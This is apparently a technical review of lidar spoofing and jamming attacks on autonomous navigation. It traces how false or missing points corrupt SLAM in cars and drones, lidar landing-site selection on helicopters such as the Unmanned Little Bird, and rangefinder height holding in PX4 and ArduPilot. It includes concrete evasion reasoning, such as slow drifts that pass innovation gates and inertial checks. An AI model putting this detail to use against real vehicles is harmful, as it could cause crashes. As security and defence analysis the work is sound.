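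In a long, smooth corridor, the side walls fix the vehicle's position from left to right and the floor fixes its height, but no surface faces along the corridor, so every position along it fits equally well. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) reports that for a robot in an office corridor, the smallest eigenvalue dropped sharply while the other five barely changed, and the lidar could no longer measure forward motion. Level ground is worse for an aircraft because it fixes only height, pitch and roll, leaving both horizontal directions and the heading undetermined.

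False points do the most harm in these open directions because few genuine points offset them. Suppose 1,000 points lie on the corridor's side walls and ten on a door frame that faces along it. Suppose also that ten false points all indicate a shift of 1 m, and that the software accepts the pairs. If the false points face sideways, they are averaged with 1,000 genuine ones and move the estimate by about 1 cm. If they face along the corridor, they are averaged with only ten and move it by 50 cm.

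Navigation software often already tests for weak directions. *LiLi* (2026) explains that the standard method flags any direction whose eigenvalue falls below a threshold and leaves the pose unchanged in that direction. Developers set such thresholds by hand (*SA-LIVO*, 2026). The test was designed to detect missing information, and false information may well defeat it. A false wall across the corridor supplies the constraint that the scene lacked, so the eigenvalue rises and the direction passes the test.

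### Random points on a simulated road

The first study of how lidar interference affects mapping by a driving car, *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (Fukunaga and Sugawara, 2024), used random false points rather than shaped objects. Fukunaga and Sugawara first measured how many of these points a laser could add to a VLP-16 outdoors. Their fitted curve falls from about 49 points per scan at 5 m to about 5 at 40 m. They then added points at the fitted rate to a simulation of a car driving through a city at 11.1 m/s without satellite or inertial navigation. All the false points lay behind the car, outside the view of its obstacle detector.

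The errors in the car's map were mainly vertical. The software had removed most road points before matching, and the sky returns no points, so there was little data left to determine height. After an attack along 40 m of road, a downhill stretch appeared in the map as a climb. Horizontal errors came later. After an attack along only 5 m of road, the car drove about another 125 m, and by then its estimated position was 5 m too far to the right. Using the false map and position, the route planner then turned the route by 3 degrees, which would have taken the car into the opposite lane after 35 m. Fukunaga and Sugawara call the 5 m attack a one-second attack, though at the simulated speed the car covers that distance in under half a second.

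The researchers tested the attack in one scene and never on a real vehicle, so the result mostly shows that scan matching does not simply average out random points. They suggest a tilt sensor as a check, since a car tilts with the road. This would not work for aircraft, which pitch independently of the ground below. The nearest equivalent is a barometer, which would show a steady altitude if lidar navigation falsely indicated a climb.

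### Open ground and built-up streets

Injecting random points is a crude attack, and later research looked for the places where a laser would do the most damage. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) scored each place along a route by how much of the information about the least constrained direction of the pose came from a single arc of the view, narrow enough for one laser to corrupt. Open areas with a few landmarks on one side scored high, while streets with buildings on all sides scored low because the untouched part of the scan was enough to determine the pose.

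In simulation, average errors were mostly below 1 m at low-scoring places and between 1.3 and 16.7 m at the highest-scoring ones, though one algorithm was already off by 7.7 m in the band just below those. Nagata and colleagues suggest that operators use the score to decide which sites need additional sensors. A drone operator could also apply the method to a planned route, given a lidar survey of the terrain.

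The team then drove a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c outdoors and compared the positions that three algorithms estimated with those from an undisturbed run:

| Algorithm | What it matches each scan against | Error under jamming | Error with an injected wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | Map built on the way | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | Map built on the way | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | Stored map | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

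The paper's main claim, errors of at least 4.2 m in all three algorithms, holds only for jamming. Even the smallest error from either attack is almost ten times the benchmark used by Nagata and colleagues, the 0.29 m that takes a car over the line on a local road. Injection was more damaging than jamming in simulation, but the real equipment could place false points on only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 beams.

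The algorithms used lidar alone, with no inertial or satellite data, which makes them easier to mislead than most aircraft would be. The team also understated the errors by measuring each one to the nearest point of the undisturbed path. An estimate on the right path but ahead of or behind the aircraft's true position would therefore count as almost correct.

In *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) added the missing sensors, but only in simulation. They studied the normal distributions transform (NDT), a scan-matching method that divides a stored map into cells and records the average position and spread of the points in each. NDT ignores any point with no mapped structure nearby, so a false wall in the middle of a road has no effect. But false points that start on a real wall and slowly slide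 away from it pull the vehicle's estimated position with them.

With a stationary simulated car running Autoware, the position errors reached 8.7–23.9 m in four scenes. Adding inertial and speed data reduced them to 7.0–12.3 m. The largest of these errors occurred on a rural road with a single cottage, where altering 5 of the 305 points left after filtering was enough to cause it. Autoware rejects a pose when the scan fits the map too poorly, which limited the errors, but only after they had reached several metres.

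The error also persists after the attack ends. Each pose estimate is the starting point for the next, so once one is several metres off, step 2 pairs genuine points with the wrong parts of the map. Tanaka and colleagues found that NDT could not recover on its own. In two simulated turns, errors of 4.9 and 6.4 m took the car into the opposite lane and on to the pavement. On the pavement its lidar detected a guardrail and vegetation, and the car stopped.

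### Success in feature-rich places

Until 2026, physical demonstrations had worked mainly in open surroundings, so there was some reason to think that city streets and building interiors might be safe. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they were. The researchers shaped the false surfaces to push the position estimate in a single direction, whereas a curved wall spreads its effect over many. They also moved the surfaces slightly from scan to scan, by little enough that the software still accepted the pairs, so the errors accumulated.

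Using public recordings from a university campus, the team simulated lasers at 100 places on each of three courses and counted a trial as a success if the position error reached 3 m. A static false wall succeeded in 22.8 per cent of trials on average and the new attack in 87.2 per cent. Two of the three algorithms, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with inertial sensors. The inertial sensors probably helped so little because they mainly supply the prediction in step 1, which a strong, consistent correction from the lidar overrides.

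An indoor attack with a real laser on a VLP-16 with an attached inertial unit had a success rate of nearly 100 per cent against all three algorithms. The 100 runs behind that figure used recorded data with different random seeds, so they show that the software fails reliably on those recordings but are weaker evidence of how often a new attack would work. The VLP-16 also lacks the protective features described earlier, and Nagata and colleagues expect random timing or pulse codes to limit the attack.

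Those features do not help against mirrors. The same group's *MirrorDrift* (2026) tested a moving mirror beside the path of an electric wheelchair carrying the AT128, a lidar with a pulse code. The three algorithms' position estimates were off by 3.5, 4.8 and 6.0 m. In simulation, most of the effect disappeared once the mirror was more than 3 m from the path. This limits the danger for aircraft to indoor flight and the last moments before touchdown.

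### Checking the lidar against inertial sensors

*D-SLAMSpoof* also proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM (inertial switching defence for SLAM). It rests on the fact that no laser can change what an accelerometer or gyroscope measures. The software compares the motion that scan matching reports with the motion that the inertial sensors report, and computes

$$D = w_{ori}\,E_{orientation} + w_{speed}\,E_{speed}$$

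E_orientation is the disagreement in direction, E_speed is the disagreement in speed, and the two weights add up to 1. This check resembles the innovation test that many flight controllers apply to single readings. When D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and continues on inertial sensors alone. Once the attack ends, it restarts the mapping from scratch and joins the new track to the old one, assuming the vehicle kept a constant velocity in between. That assumption roughly holds for a car on a straight road, but not for a drone that brakes and turns when it detects trouble.

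In simulation, with weights tuned on one course and tested on others, the method caught 97 per cent of the attack-induced errors, and 96 per cent of its alarms were genuine. Nagata and colleagues plot the remaining drift as a curve without the sharp jump in error, but give no figure in metres. They did not test the defence on a real vehicle, and they acknowledge that choosing the weights is hard when the route is not known in advance.

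A slow attack is the obvious way round it. The comparison cannot detect a false speed smaller than the error of the inertial sensors themselves, and that error grows with time. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite about 2 m of position error in 30 seconds for a highly accurate inertial unit. If a constant acceleration error a causes it, then the position error is

$$\Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

which gives a = 0.0044 m/s². The speed error reaches 0.1 m/s after 23 seconds, and the position error reaches 8 m after one minute and 32 m after two. Small drones carry cheaper sensors. A tilt error of only 0.1 degrees makes the software mistake a little gravity for horizontal acceleration, which alone adds up to nearly 8 m in 30 seconds.

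The inertial estimate also starts with any error already in the software's estimates when it switched. If the attack had already corrupted the speed by 0.2 m/s, that adds another 6 m of position error in 30 seconds. Ground vehicles can limit this error with wheel sensors, which measure speed directly and which *D-SLAMSpoof* counts among the inertial sources. An aircraft in flight needs a substitute, such as a downward camera or a Doppler radar, and the camera has its own weaknesses.

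### How much error each phase of flight can absorb

The rest of this section is inferred from the ground results, for an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation and takes its position from a lidar map. The 8.4 m from the *SLAMSpoof* road test serves as a plausible bad case.

In cruise, an 8.4 m error does little direct harm, because a delivery drone at 120 m has few things to hit and should be much farther than 8.4 m from other traffic. But lidar positioning is weakest in cruise. Scans of level fields don't constrain horizontal position, and a sensor with the VLP-16's 100 m range would not reach the ground at all. An error can therefore grow unnoticed and persist into the descent.

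In low flight among obstacles, the danger from a wrong map position depends on how the aircraft avoids them. A live scan shows where a tree is relative to the aircraft, so a wrong map position does not matter. This is what saved the simulated car that stopped on the pavement. But wires return too few points for a live scan to detect them reliably, so a careful operator uses the map to keep clear of them. If a route is planned 10 m from a power line, an 8.4 m error towards the line would bring the aircraft within 1.6 m of it. On sloping ground, a position error also causes a height error in any aircraft that calculates its height by subtracting mapped elevation from altitude. On a gradient of one in five, an 8.4 m error up or down the slope changes the calculated height by 1.7 m.

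Landing tolerates the least position error. On a pad 3 m wide, the aircraft can be off centre by at most 1.5 m minus half its own width, so even the smallest error in the *SLAMSpoof* road test, 2.8 m, would make it miss the pad. Inspection flights inside tunnels are nearly as demanding, because clearances are tight and the corridor geometry leaves position unconstrained in one direction. The drone can't climb away, and if it hovered on inertial sensors alone, with the 0.1 degree tilt error, it would drift 2 m in about 15 seconds. The lidar can usually still measure the distance to the side walls, though.

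How long the aircraft must rely on inertial navigation therefore depends on when it detects the attack. Descending from 120 m at 3 m/s takes 40 seconds, and in that time even the accurate inertial unit drifts about 3.6 m, too far to land on the pad. From 15 m the descent takes five seconds and the drift is about 6 cm, so finishing the landing is reasonable if the speed estimate was still accurate when the aircraft switched to inertial navigation. If that estimate was already off by 0.2 m/s, the aircraft would touch down about 1 m off centre.

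## A helicopter that chooses its own landing site by lidar

An aircraft landing on a prepared pad mainly needs an accurate position, but a helicopter landing in an unfamiliar field must also judge the ground before it descends. Several full-size helicopters have done this with lidar in the past fifteen years or so, usually with a pilot aboard to take over. Their designers published the tests that a patch of ground must pass, so false readings can be traced through the software to see which would cause a bad landing. This analysis is theoretical, because the published flights involved no deliberate interference.

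### From points to a landing site

Carnegie Mellon University built the best-documented system, for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with a rotor 8.3 m across. In the task described in *Self-Aware Helicopters* (Chamberlain, Scherer and Singh, 2011), the software receives an injured person's coordinates and a list of no-fly zones, and has to find a landing site from which a medical crew could reach the casualty on foot. The system completed eight such missions at Boeing's test site in Mesa, Arizona. For some, the team cluttered the best landing areas with pallets, plastic boxes and other low obstacles.

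The helicopter surveys the area at about 40 knots (21 m/s) and 150 feet (46 m), with the lidar pointing straight down. The lidar scans a line across the direction of flight 100 times a second, so the lines fall about 21 cm apart. The helicopter passes over each spot only once, and a 3 m square directly below collects roughly 460 points in 0.15 seconds. Scherer and colleagues set the smallest dangerous obstacle at 15 cm, the height of a rail. Their formula limits the speed to the obstacle's size multiplied by the scan rate, which gives 15 m/s, although they state 20 m/s. At 21 m/s, a thin object lying across the flight path could fall between two lines even without interference.

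The software then sorts the points into a grid of 3 m squares and fits a plane to each by least squares:

$$\min_{A,B,C}\ \sum_i (A x_i + B y_i + C - z_i)^2, \qquad \text{slope} = \arctan\sqrt{A^2+B^2}$$

Here x_i and y_i are the horizontal coordinates of a point and z_i is its height. A square passes this coarse evaluation if it holds more than 15 points, the standard deviation of their heights is under 50 cm, the slope is under 5 degrees, and the roughness (the average squared distance from the plane) is under a set limit. The software combines neighbouring squares to cover the whole rotor disc.

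The minimum of 15 points is a weaker requirement than Scherer and colleagues suggest. They equate it with one point every 20 cm, but 15 points spread evenly over nine square metres are about 77 cm apart. A spacing of 20 cm takes more than 200 points, which is close to the figure they use in the next step.

The fine evaluation step joins the points into a mesh of triangles and lowers a virtual helicopter onto it at eight headings. Each skid rests on the highest point under its front half and the highest point under its rear half, which determines how far the helicopter would roll and pitch. The software also measures the area between the skids and the ground. This catches sites such as railway tracks, where a helicopter could sit level with its skids across the rails and most of their length in the air. Finally, it rejects the position if the fuselage or tail would touch the mesh.

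For each site, the software also tests straight descents from several directions, each ending in a low hover, and requires an obstacle-free abort path within 45 degrees of the approach. It plans a walking route from the site to the injured person. It then scores the sites that pass, using a weighted sum of seven terms that include slope and roughness, skid contact, clearance under the fuselage, distance to the injured person and the quality of the approach.

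The designers set the weights by hand. The weights affect which acceptable site the helicopter chooses, but they cannot make a site acceptable if it failed a test. When the team cluttered the runway in one trial, the helicopter landed in a small clear space just north of the casualty, although Scherer and colleagues had expected it to stay on the runway. False obstacles would affect the choice of site in the same way as real ones.

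### Later helicopters

The U.S. Army ran its own programme on a research Black Hawk, the JUH-60A. Defense Daily dates its first such test to 5 November 2012. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California*, the aircraft flew for two hours over the Diablo Range, using a laser ranging system to sense terrain. It went on to fly about 750 km autonomously, avoiding wires and other obstacles and selecting landing sites. It reached 114 knots (59 m/s) in sensor-guided flight, according to *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight* by Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues.

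Goerzen and colleagues describe Black Hawk flights in 2022 and 2023 in which the pilot was more involved. As the helicopter arrives, it points its lidar at the landing area, slows the scan to collect denser data, and shows the pilot a map with candidate landing points. It descends only after the pilot has picked one. The pilot can check the site by looking out of the window, but the map and the candidates come from the same lidar returns.

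The Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, put similar technology on a UH-1 helicopter to resupply marines. Its scanning lidar detected large obstacles within 800 m and, with specialised software, wires at up to 400 m while the helicopter flew at 30 m/s. Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed 21 of its flights from December 2017 to May 2018 in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings under controlled conditions in Virginia and 46 more at a desert training base in California. The contract required landing sites to have a clear circle of 10 m radius with another 10 m to the nearest obstacle, and a slope under 3 degrees, half the slope the UH-1 can tolerate.

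In Virginia the software met every requirement and abandoned its approach when someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone. In California it treated desert shrubs as obstacles and rejected sites that the safety pilot considered usable. It also avoided a spot that marines had marked with sandbags, because it classed the sandbags as an obstruction. Costello and colleagues judged none of its decisions unsafe but concluded that the Navy would not have certified it to do a pilot's job.

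These were all demonstrations, and newer aircraft have followed. By the summer of 2025 Near Earth Autonomy, which supplied the AACUS lidar system, had flown a converted surplus Black Hawk automatically from takeoff to landing, according to Autonomy Global's *Near Earth Autonomy and Team Fly Uncrewed Logistics Black Hawks*. Naval News' *Airbus and Lakota Connector Partners Successfully Execute Fourth Autonomous Flight Test* reports that by April 2026 an Airbus H145 helicopter had evaluated a landing zone in a test, detected obstacles on it and diverted to another site. It is unclear how much either aircraft depends on lidar. Of all these aircraft, only the Little Bird has software whose thresholds are public in enough detail to trace an error through it.

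### Three errors traced through the software

Suppose that interference adds points 2 m above a flat square that already holds 460 genuine points. About 33 false points push the standard deviation of the heights above 50 cm, and the square fails the coarse evaluation. For the fine evaluation, the software keeps only about 200 points per square and discards the rest at random. If it keeps even one false point under the virtual fuselage, that point creates a spike in the mesh and the software rejects the position. A lone false point is kept less than half the time, but with five, the chance that at least one is kept is about 94 per cent.

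False obstacles that appear during the survey make the helicopter land somewhere else, as the real clutter did. If they appear during the final approach, the helicopter aborts the landing, as it did for the golf cart. Both outcomes are safer than landing on an obstacle, but an attacker who can make the helicopter reject good sites can also influence where it lands, or leave it with nowhere to land.

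Jamming is more dangerous when it removes some of a square's points than when it removes all of them, because a square with no points fails for lack of data. The minimum is 15 points, only 3 per cent of what the survey normally collects, so a square can lose most of its points and still pass. If the lost points came from a plastic box and the remaining ones from the ground around it, a plane fits the remaining points well. The mesh then fills the gap with flat triangles, and the virtual skids come down on ground that the lidar never measured. The fine evaluation, as published, has no step that distinguishes measured surfaces from interpolated ones.

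The helicopter switches its lidar to a forward scan on the final descent, partly to find obstacles that the survey missed. The survey and the forward scan use the same sensor, so a laser beside the landing site could corrupt both.

If every lidar return places the ground 1 m too low, the measured slope and roughness do not change and the site passes. The helicopter then stops its descent 2 m above the real ground instead of the intended 3 m. A shift that varies across the site can hide a slope. A 5 degree slope changes the ground height by 73 cm across the 8.3 m rotor disc, so a false gradient of the same size in the opposite direction makes it look level. The AACUS limits were more forgiving, because a site measured at 3 degrees could have had a real slope of up to 6 degrees without exceeding what the airframe can take.

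Random errors are easier to catch than smooth ones. The false shapes in the car experiments jumped by about 35 cm from scan to scan. On a landing site, jumps of that size would look like rough ground.

A navigation error also shifts the mapped ground. A constant error does no harm here, because the map and the helicopter's position are wrong by the same amount. But if the error changes between the survey and the touchdown, the helicopter can land 10 feet to the left of the intended spot, on a small boulder, in an example from Chamberlain and colleagues. Scherer and colleagues found that the coarse evaluation tolerates height errors but the fine one does not tolerate misplaced points. Even with satellite corrections accurate to a centimetre, they considered their navigation system too imprecise to judge sites ahead of the helicopter during the descent.

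### Ground that the lidar has not seen

The effect of missing points depends on how the software treats places without data. When choosing a landing site, the Little Bird system rejected squares without enough points. But when planning the walking route, it treated unmeasured ground as passable, because a single lost packet of lidar data at a narrow point could otherwise make every site look unreachable.

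The team tested the approach with and without a penalty for descending over unsurveyed ground. Without the penalty, the helicopter flew in from the north over terrain it had not mapped and relied on the forward scan to detect obstacles. With the penalty, it made a hooked turn and came back over the area it had just surveyed, even though this took it closer to mining equipment and a raised crane. Chamberlain and colleagues thought the penalty was probably safer until they had tested obstacle avoidance during an aborted landing.

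If the software assumes unobserved ground is free of obstacles, an attacker who removes lidar points makes the aircraft fly on as though nothing were there. If it assumes such ground is unsafe, the same attack keeps the aircraft from landing, which uses up fuel and time. Not landing is usually the better outcome, but the aircraft needs a rule for ending the search. Scherer and colleagues noticed a natural version of this problem over water, which sometimes returned no light. The software correctly rejected the area but might have kept going back to search it.

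AACUS classified the ground more finely. Its map marked ground as safe only when the data were dense enough to rule out a small object. Other colours meant that the software had seen no object but could not yet rule out a small, medium or large one, and black meant that it had no data or had not evaluated the area. The map filled in as the helicopter came closer. On such a map, jamming that thins out the points should turn a site from "safe" back to "not yet known", whereas the Little Bird would still accept the site if its minimum of 15 points was met.

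Obstacle maps for flight raise the same question in a different form, because beams that point at the sky never return. The Little Bird avoided obstacles with an evidence grid, which divides space into small blocks and keeps a running estimate of whether something occupies each one. With the estimate L expressed as the logarithm of the odds, each new scan updates it by

$$L_{new} = L_{old} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

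where p is the probability of an obstacle that the new scan alone suggests. Suppose that a return from inside the block means p = 0.7, and a beam that passes through it to something farther away means p = 0.4. A return then adds 0.85 and a passing beam subtracts 0.41. These values are assumptions for illustration.

After the lidar detects an obstacle five times, the obstacle's estimate is about 4.2. If jamming then removes its returns and the software ignores empty beams, the estimate stays at 4.2 and the obstacle remains on the map. If spoofing instead moves the returns to a point behind the obstacle, each scan counts as evidence that the space is clear, and the estimate drops below zero after eleven scans. Treating unobserved space as unsafe does not prevent this, because the map wrongly records the space as observed and free. If the software treated every empty beam as clear, jamming could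 also erase obstacles.

The grid also limits the damage from scattered false points. One false return adds 0.85 to a block, and three beams passing through that block cancel it. Goerzen and colleagues include random false points in their simulated lidar to make sure the grid filters them out near the aircraft. Their simulation also contains lost returns and a slow drift in the sensor's estimated position and angle, but these are random errors calibrated on flight data. An attack that puts a false return in the same block on every scan would pass the filter.

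The Army software also needs manual input over water. The lidar received few or no returns from water in the July 2023 flight, so the team enters a horizontal surface as a no-fly boundary before crossing any body of water more than about 1 km wide. This suggests that the planner does not treat unobserved space below the aircraft as solid.

### Brownout

Dust is the closest natural comparison to an attack during landing. In a desert, the rotor can blow up enough dust to hide the ground from the crew, which pilots call brownout. The AACUS team worried that the lidar would not penetrate the dust and that the software would abort good landings. Costello and colleagues report no problems in near-brownout conditions, and on one flight in May 2018 the helicopter landed in what the safety pilot considered full brownout.

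This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attack. Dust thickens late in the descent, after the helicopter has mapped the site from clearer air, and it does not selectively hide a box. Lidars that record several echoes per pulse can also detect the ground behind thin dust, whereas a strong false echo may hide the true one. The flight does show that the system could land in heavy dust. A stricter rule that aborted the landing whenever lidar points disappeared would protect better against jamming but might make desert landings impossible.

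In February 2017, the Army also flew a combination of sensors, including radar and lidar, in smoke, fog and rain in Germany and in blowing snow in Switzerland (Fujizawa, Szoboszlay and colleagues, 2017, *Degraded visual environment mitigation program NATO flight trials*). Radar is useful in such conditions because it depends less on a clear optical path, and a laser aimed at the lidar would not affect it. But it shows less detail, and Chamberlain and colleagues ruled it out for judging landing sites because sharp enough resolution would have required a large antenna.

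### How detection range limits speed

Away from the landing site, interference can do harm without hiding an obstacle completely. It only has to delay detection until the helicopter is too close to stop. The stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, t the time before the helicopter starts to slow down and a the deceleration. With an assumed reaction time of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the distances are:

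| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 150 m | 210 m |
| 40 m/s | 80 m | 267 m | 347 m |
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 417 m | 517 m |
| 59 m/s | 119 m | 586 m | 705 m |

Both assumptions are reasonable. The Army planner works out a new route every two seconds, so it can take almost that long to respond to an obstacle that appears just after an update. The deceleration is about a third of gravity, and a helicopter using only its rotor to slow at that rate would have to pitch its nose up by about 17 degrees.

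Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest that a helicopter can fly and still stop within a given detection range d:

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

Under the assumed values, a helicopter with a lidar range of 200 m can fly at up to about 29 m/s and still stop within that range. The AACUS range of 800 m for large obstacles allows 63 m/s, and its 400 m range for wires allows 43 m/s. Wire detection worked at 30 m/s, which left a margin of 190 m. The Army's four flight modes range from 30 m/s on approach to 59 m/s in cruise, and even the slowest needs slightly more than 200 m to stop.

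If interference cuts the detection range to 200 m, a helicopter flying at 50 m/s covers half of that distance before it begins to slow down, and would hit the obstacle at about 44 m/s. A helicopter can often climb or turn instead of stopping, so the table describes a bad case, such as a valley or a row of cables whose full height the software has not mapped. In turns, the Army software allowed banks of 30 degrees, but Goerzen and colleagues found that the lidar's limited field of view held it to about 10 degrees.

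The safe response to a shorter lidar range is to slow down, but the flight software has to detect that the range has shrunk. It can do this by tracking how far ahead it has observed clear space and setting the helicopter's speed from that distance. If it instead assumes that the lidar always detects wires at 400 m, it will keep the same speed and treat a lack of returns as evidence that the path is clear.

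### Which errors would change the flight path

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge how far an error would travel. The 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues traced attacks from one part of a vehicle's software to the next, and Zhang and colleagues add conditions to each step. Their graphs link attacks, software errors and physical consequences, and each link specifies the properties an error must have to cause the next one. The work covers 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones.

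Three of the conditions are useful here. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error. Continuity, or persistence, is whether the error lasts over successive scans. It matters because filters and tracking software correct brief faults. The third is the distance between the vehicle and the false or hidden object. Only something close to the vehicle's path triggers an immediate reaction.

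The paper's main lidar example is a ghost car ahead of a self-driving one. A ghost within 5 m would cause hard braking directly, but it is hard to create because a real car that close returns a dense cloud of points. A moving ghost farther away is more practical. It is too distant to matter at first, but if it persists, the tracking software follows it, the prediction software extrapolates its path into a collision, and the planner brakes.

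A landing helicopter changes this assessment. The published tests on the Little Bird do not recognise objects, so a false obstacle need not look like anything. Applying the three conditions to the errors traced above gives the following, as an inference from the software's design:

| Error | Precision needed | Persistence needed | Distance | Effect on the flight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False points on a good site | Low, since a few raised points are enough | Under a second in the survey, or long enough on approach to register as an obstacle | At the site | The helicopter picks another site or aborts |
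| Missing points over an obstacle | High, since enough ground points must remain around it | Through the survey and the forward scan | At the site | No change, and the helicopter lands on the obstacle |
| Shifted ground surface | High, since the shift must be smooth across the site | Until touchdown | Directly below | The hover is too low or too high, or a steep site passes |
| Shortened range in forward flight | Low | Several seconds | Hundreds of metres ahead | No change until it is too late to stop |

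False points are the easiest way to change the flight path, but they mostly push it in a safe direction. Errors that hide a reason to change the path are more dangerous. Of the two such errors that act at the landing site, a missing obstacle seems more plausible than a smoothly shifted surface, because jamming is simpler and worked on most of the car lidars in the laser experiments. The hard part is leaving the right ground points in place, and a higher minimum number of points would make that harder.

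The persistence condition also works differently for a map. A car's tracking software may discard a false reading that lasts 0.15 seconds. In the Little Bird's survey, the lidar spends only 0.15 seconds on a 3 m square, and whatever it records there stays in the landing map until the helicopter measures the square again. A short attack at the right moment could therefore do as much as a long one, though the short window makes the attack harder to aim and time.

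In forward flight, the attack is limited mainly by distance. To use up the 190 m margin that AACUS had for wires at 30 m/s, jamming would have to begin when the helicopter was 400 m from the wire and last about six seconds. A laser beside the wire would have to work at 210 to 400 m, two to four times the longest range in the car tests. An attacker could stand closer to the route, but the helicopter would pass sooner.

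Zhang and colleagues built their graphs by hand, without measured probabilities, and 15 specialists in vehicle security checked a sample of them. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53 per cent approved of how they handled uncertainty. The framework can rank the errors by what an attacker would need to cause each one, but it can't estimate how often any of them would succeed against a helicopter.

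## A small drone that holds its height with a laser rangefinder

The Little Bird's lidar collected about 460 points from each 3 m square before the software evaluated it. Many small drones instead carry only a laser rangefinder, a lidar with one beam that points straight down, and use the single distance it returns to hold their height. The widely used open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 both support this. Their developers publish the settings and checks, so anyone can work out how a wrong distance becomes a change of height. There are no published laser attacks in flight, so the evidence comes from the documentation, users' accounts of natural errors, and studies that put false data into the software instead of the sensor.

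### Moving the target or moving the estimate

The software can respond to a range reading by changing either its target altitude or its estimate of its current altitude. ArduPilot's *Surface Tracking* describes the first approach, which works at low altitude in nearly all flight modes. The pilot's throttle stick sets a height above the ground as measured by the rangefinder, and the target altitude rises and falls with the surface. PX4's *Terrain Following/Holding* describes a similar arrangement, in which a small separate filter estimates the altitude of the ground and the autopilot keeps its target a fixed distance above that estimate.

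The second approach, fusion, feeds the range reading into the main state estimator alongside barometer and satellite navigation data, so the reading shifts the drone's altitude estimate.

A reading that is 1 m too long makes the drone descend by 1 m in both cases. In the first, the software interprets the reading as a drop in the ground and lowers the target altitude. The altitude estimate still comes from other sensors and records the descent correctly, so a minimum-altitude limit can stop the descent. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* includes such a limit, a fence that operators can measure from sea level or from the take-off point, but two of the fence's three automatic settings switch it off during automatic landings. In the second case, the software interprets the reading as a rise of the drone. The false reading enters the altitude estimate itself, so the estimate stays at 10 m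 throughout the descent and the fence does not trigger.

Both groups of developers prefer the first approach. ArduPilot's instructions warn against making the rangefinder the estimator's source of vertical position. PX4 recommends terrain hold over fusion because its normal estimator is generally more reliable than a distance sensor.

By default, PX4 fuses range readings only when the drone is below 5 m and moving slower than 1 m/s, according to its *Parameter Reference* for version 1.14. This is meant to help during take-off and landing, when air from the rotors disturbs the barometer. The rangefinder therefore has the most influence in the last few metres of a descent, where there is least room for error.

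### One reading through the filter

The earlier example of a drone's height filter used a fixed gain of 0.3. A Kalman filter calculates the gain afresh for each reading from two variances, P for the height estimate and R for the sensor. For a predicted height x and a reading z, the steps are

$$\nu = z - x, \qquad S = P + R, \qquad K = \frac{P}{S}$$

$$x_{new} = x + K\nu, \qquad P_{new} = (1-K)P$$

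Here ν is the innovation, S its variance and K the gain. Before applying the correction, the filter checks that the innovation is plausible. It accepts the reading only if

$$|\nu| \le g\sqrt{S}$$

where g is the innovation gate, a number of standard deviations. PX4's default for the rangefinder in version 1.14 is 5, and the default sensor error is 0.1 m, which makes R equal to 0.01.

Suppose the estimate is 10.0 m with a variance of 0.04. Then S is 0.05, the innovation's standard deviation is about 0.22 m, and the gate extends about 1.1 m on either side of the estimate. A reading of 12.0 m gives an innovation of 2.0 m, so the filter rejects it. A reading of 11.0 m passes. The gain is 0.8, so the estimate moves to 10.8 m, and a drone told to hold 10 m descends by 0.8 m. If the readings stay 1 m too long and no other sensor corrects the estimate, later updates bring the total descent to 1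 m.

This calculation simplifies PX4 in two respects. At 10 m, the default settings would not fuse the reading at all, so the example applies to a drone whose operator has switched fusion on permanently, as PX4 suggests for indoor flight over flat floors. PX4 also increases the assumed sensor error with distance, by 0.05 m per metre in version 1.14. If the two errors are independent, the variance at 10 m is 0.26 instead of 0.01, which changes the result considerably:

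| Reading | Sensor error fixed at 0.1 m | Sensor error growing with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0 m | Accepted, estimate becomes 10.8 m | Accepted, estimate becomes 10.13 m |
| 12.0 m | Rejected | Accepted, estimate becomes 10.27 m |
| 13.0 m | Rejected | Rejected |

A filter that assumes a noisier sensor accepts larger errors but gives each one less weight. This reduces the effect of a single bad reading but makes the filter more vulnerable to a persistent error. Twenty consecutive readings of 12.0 m would move the height estimate by about 1.5 m if the drone stayed where it was and no other sensor contributed.

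### Why a jump is easier to catch than a drift

A jump puts the whole error into one innovation, whereas a drift spreads it over many. Suppose the rangefinder reports ten times a second and its error grows by 0.2 m every second, or 2 cm per reading. With the gain at 0.8, the innovation settles at about 2.5 cm, far inside a gate of 1.1 m, because the prediction already includes most of the earlier error. The controller keeps the estimate at 10 m by making the drone descend, so the reading also stays near 10 m while the drone sinks at 0.2 m/s. If nothing intervenes, the drone reaches the ground after 50 seconds.

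The gate doesn't always stop a jump either. While the filter rejects readings, its uncertainty about the height grows, which widens the gate. In the example, a reading of 12.0 m would pass once the variance of the estimate had risen from 0.04 to 0.15. After five seconds of inconsistent readings, PX4 also checks whether another height source is active. If one is, PX4 marks the rangefinder as faulty and continues without it. If the rangefinder is the only source, PX4 resets the height to the current reading. A drone with no other height source, set to hold 10 m and receiving a steady false reading of 12 m, would ignore the error for five seconds and then descend by 2 m.

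The reset is sensible because when the only height sensor disagrees with the accelerometers for that long, the accelerometers have usually drifted. The rule works for ordinary faults but fails when someone causes the fault deliberately. The remedy is a second active height source.

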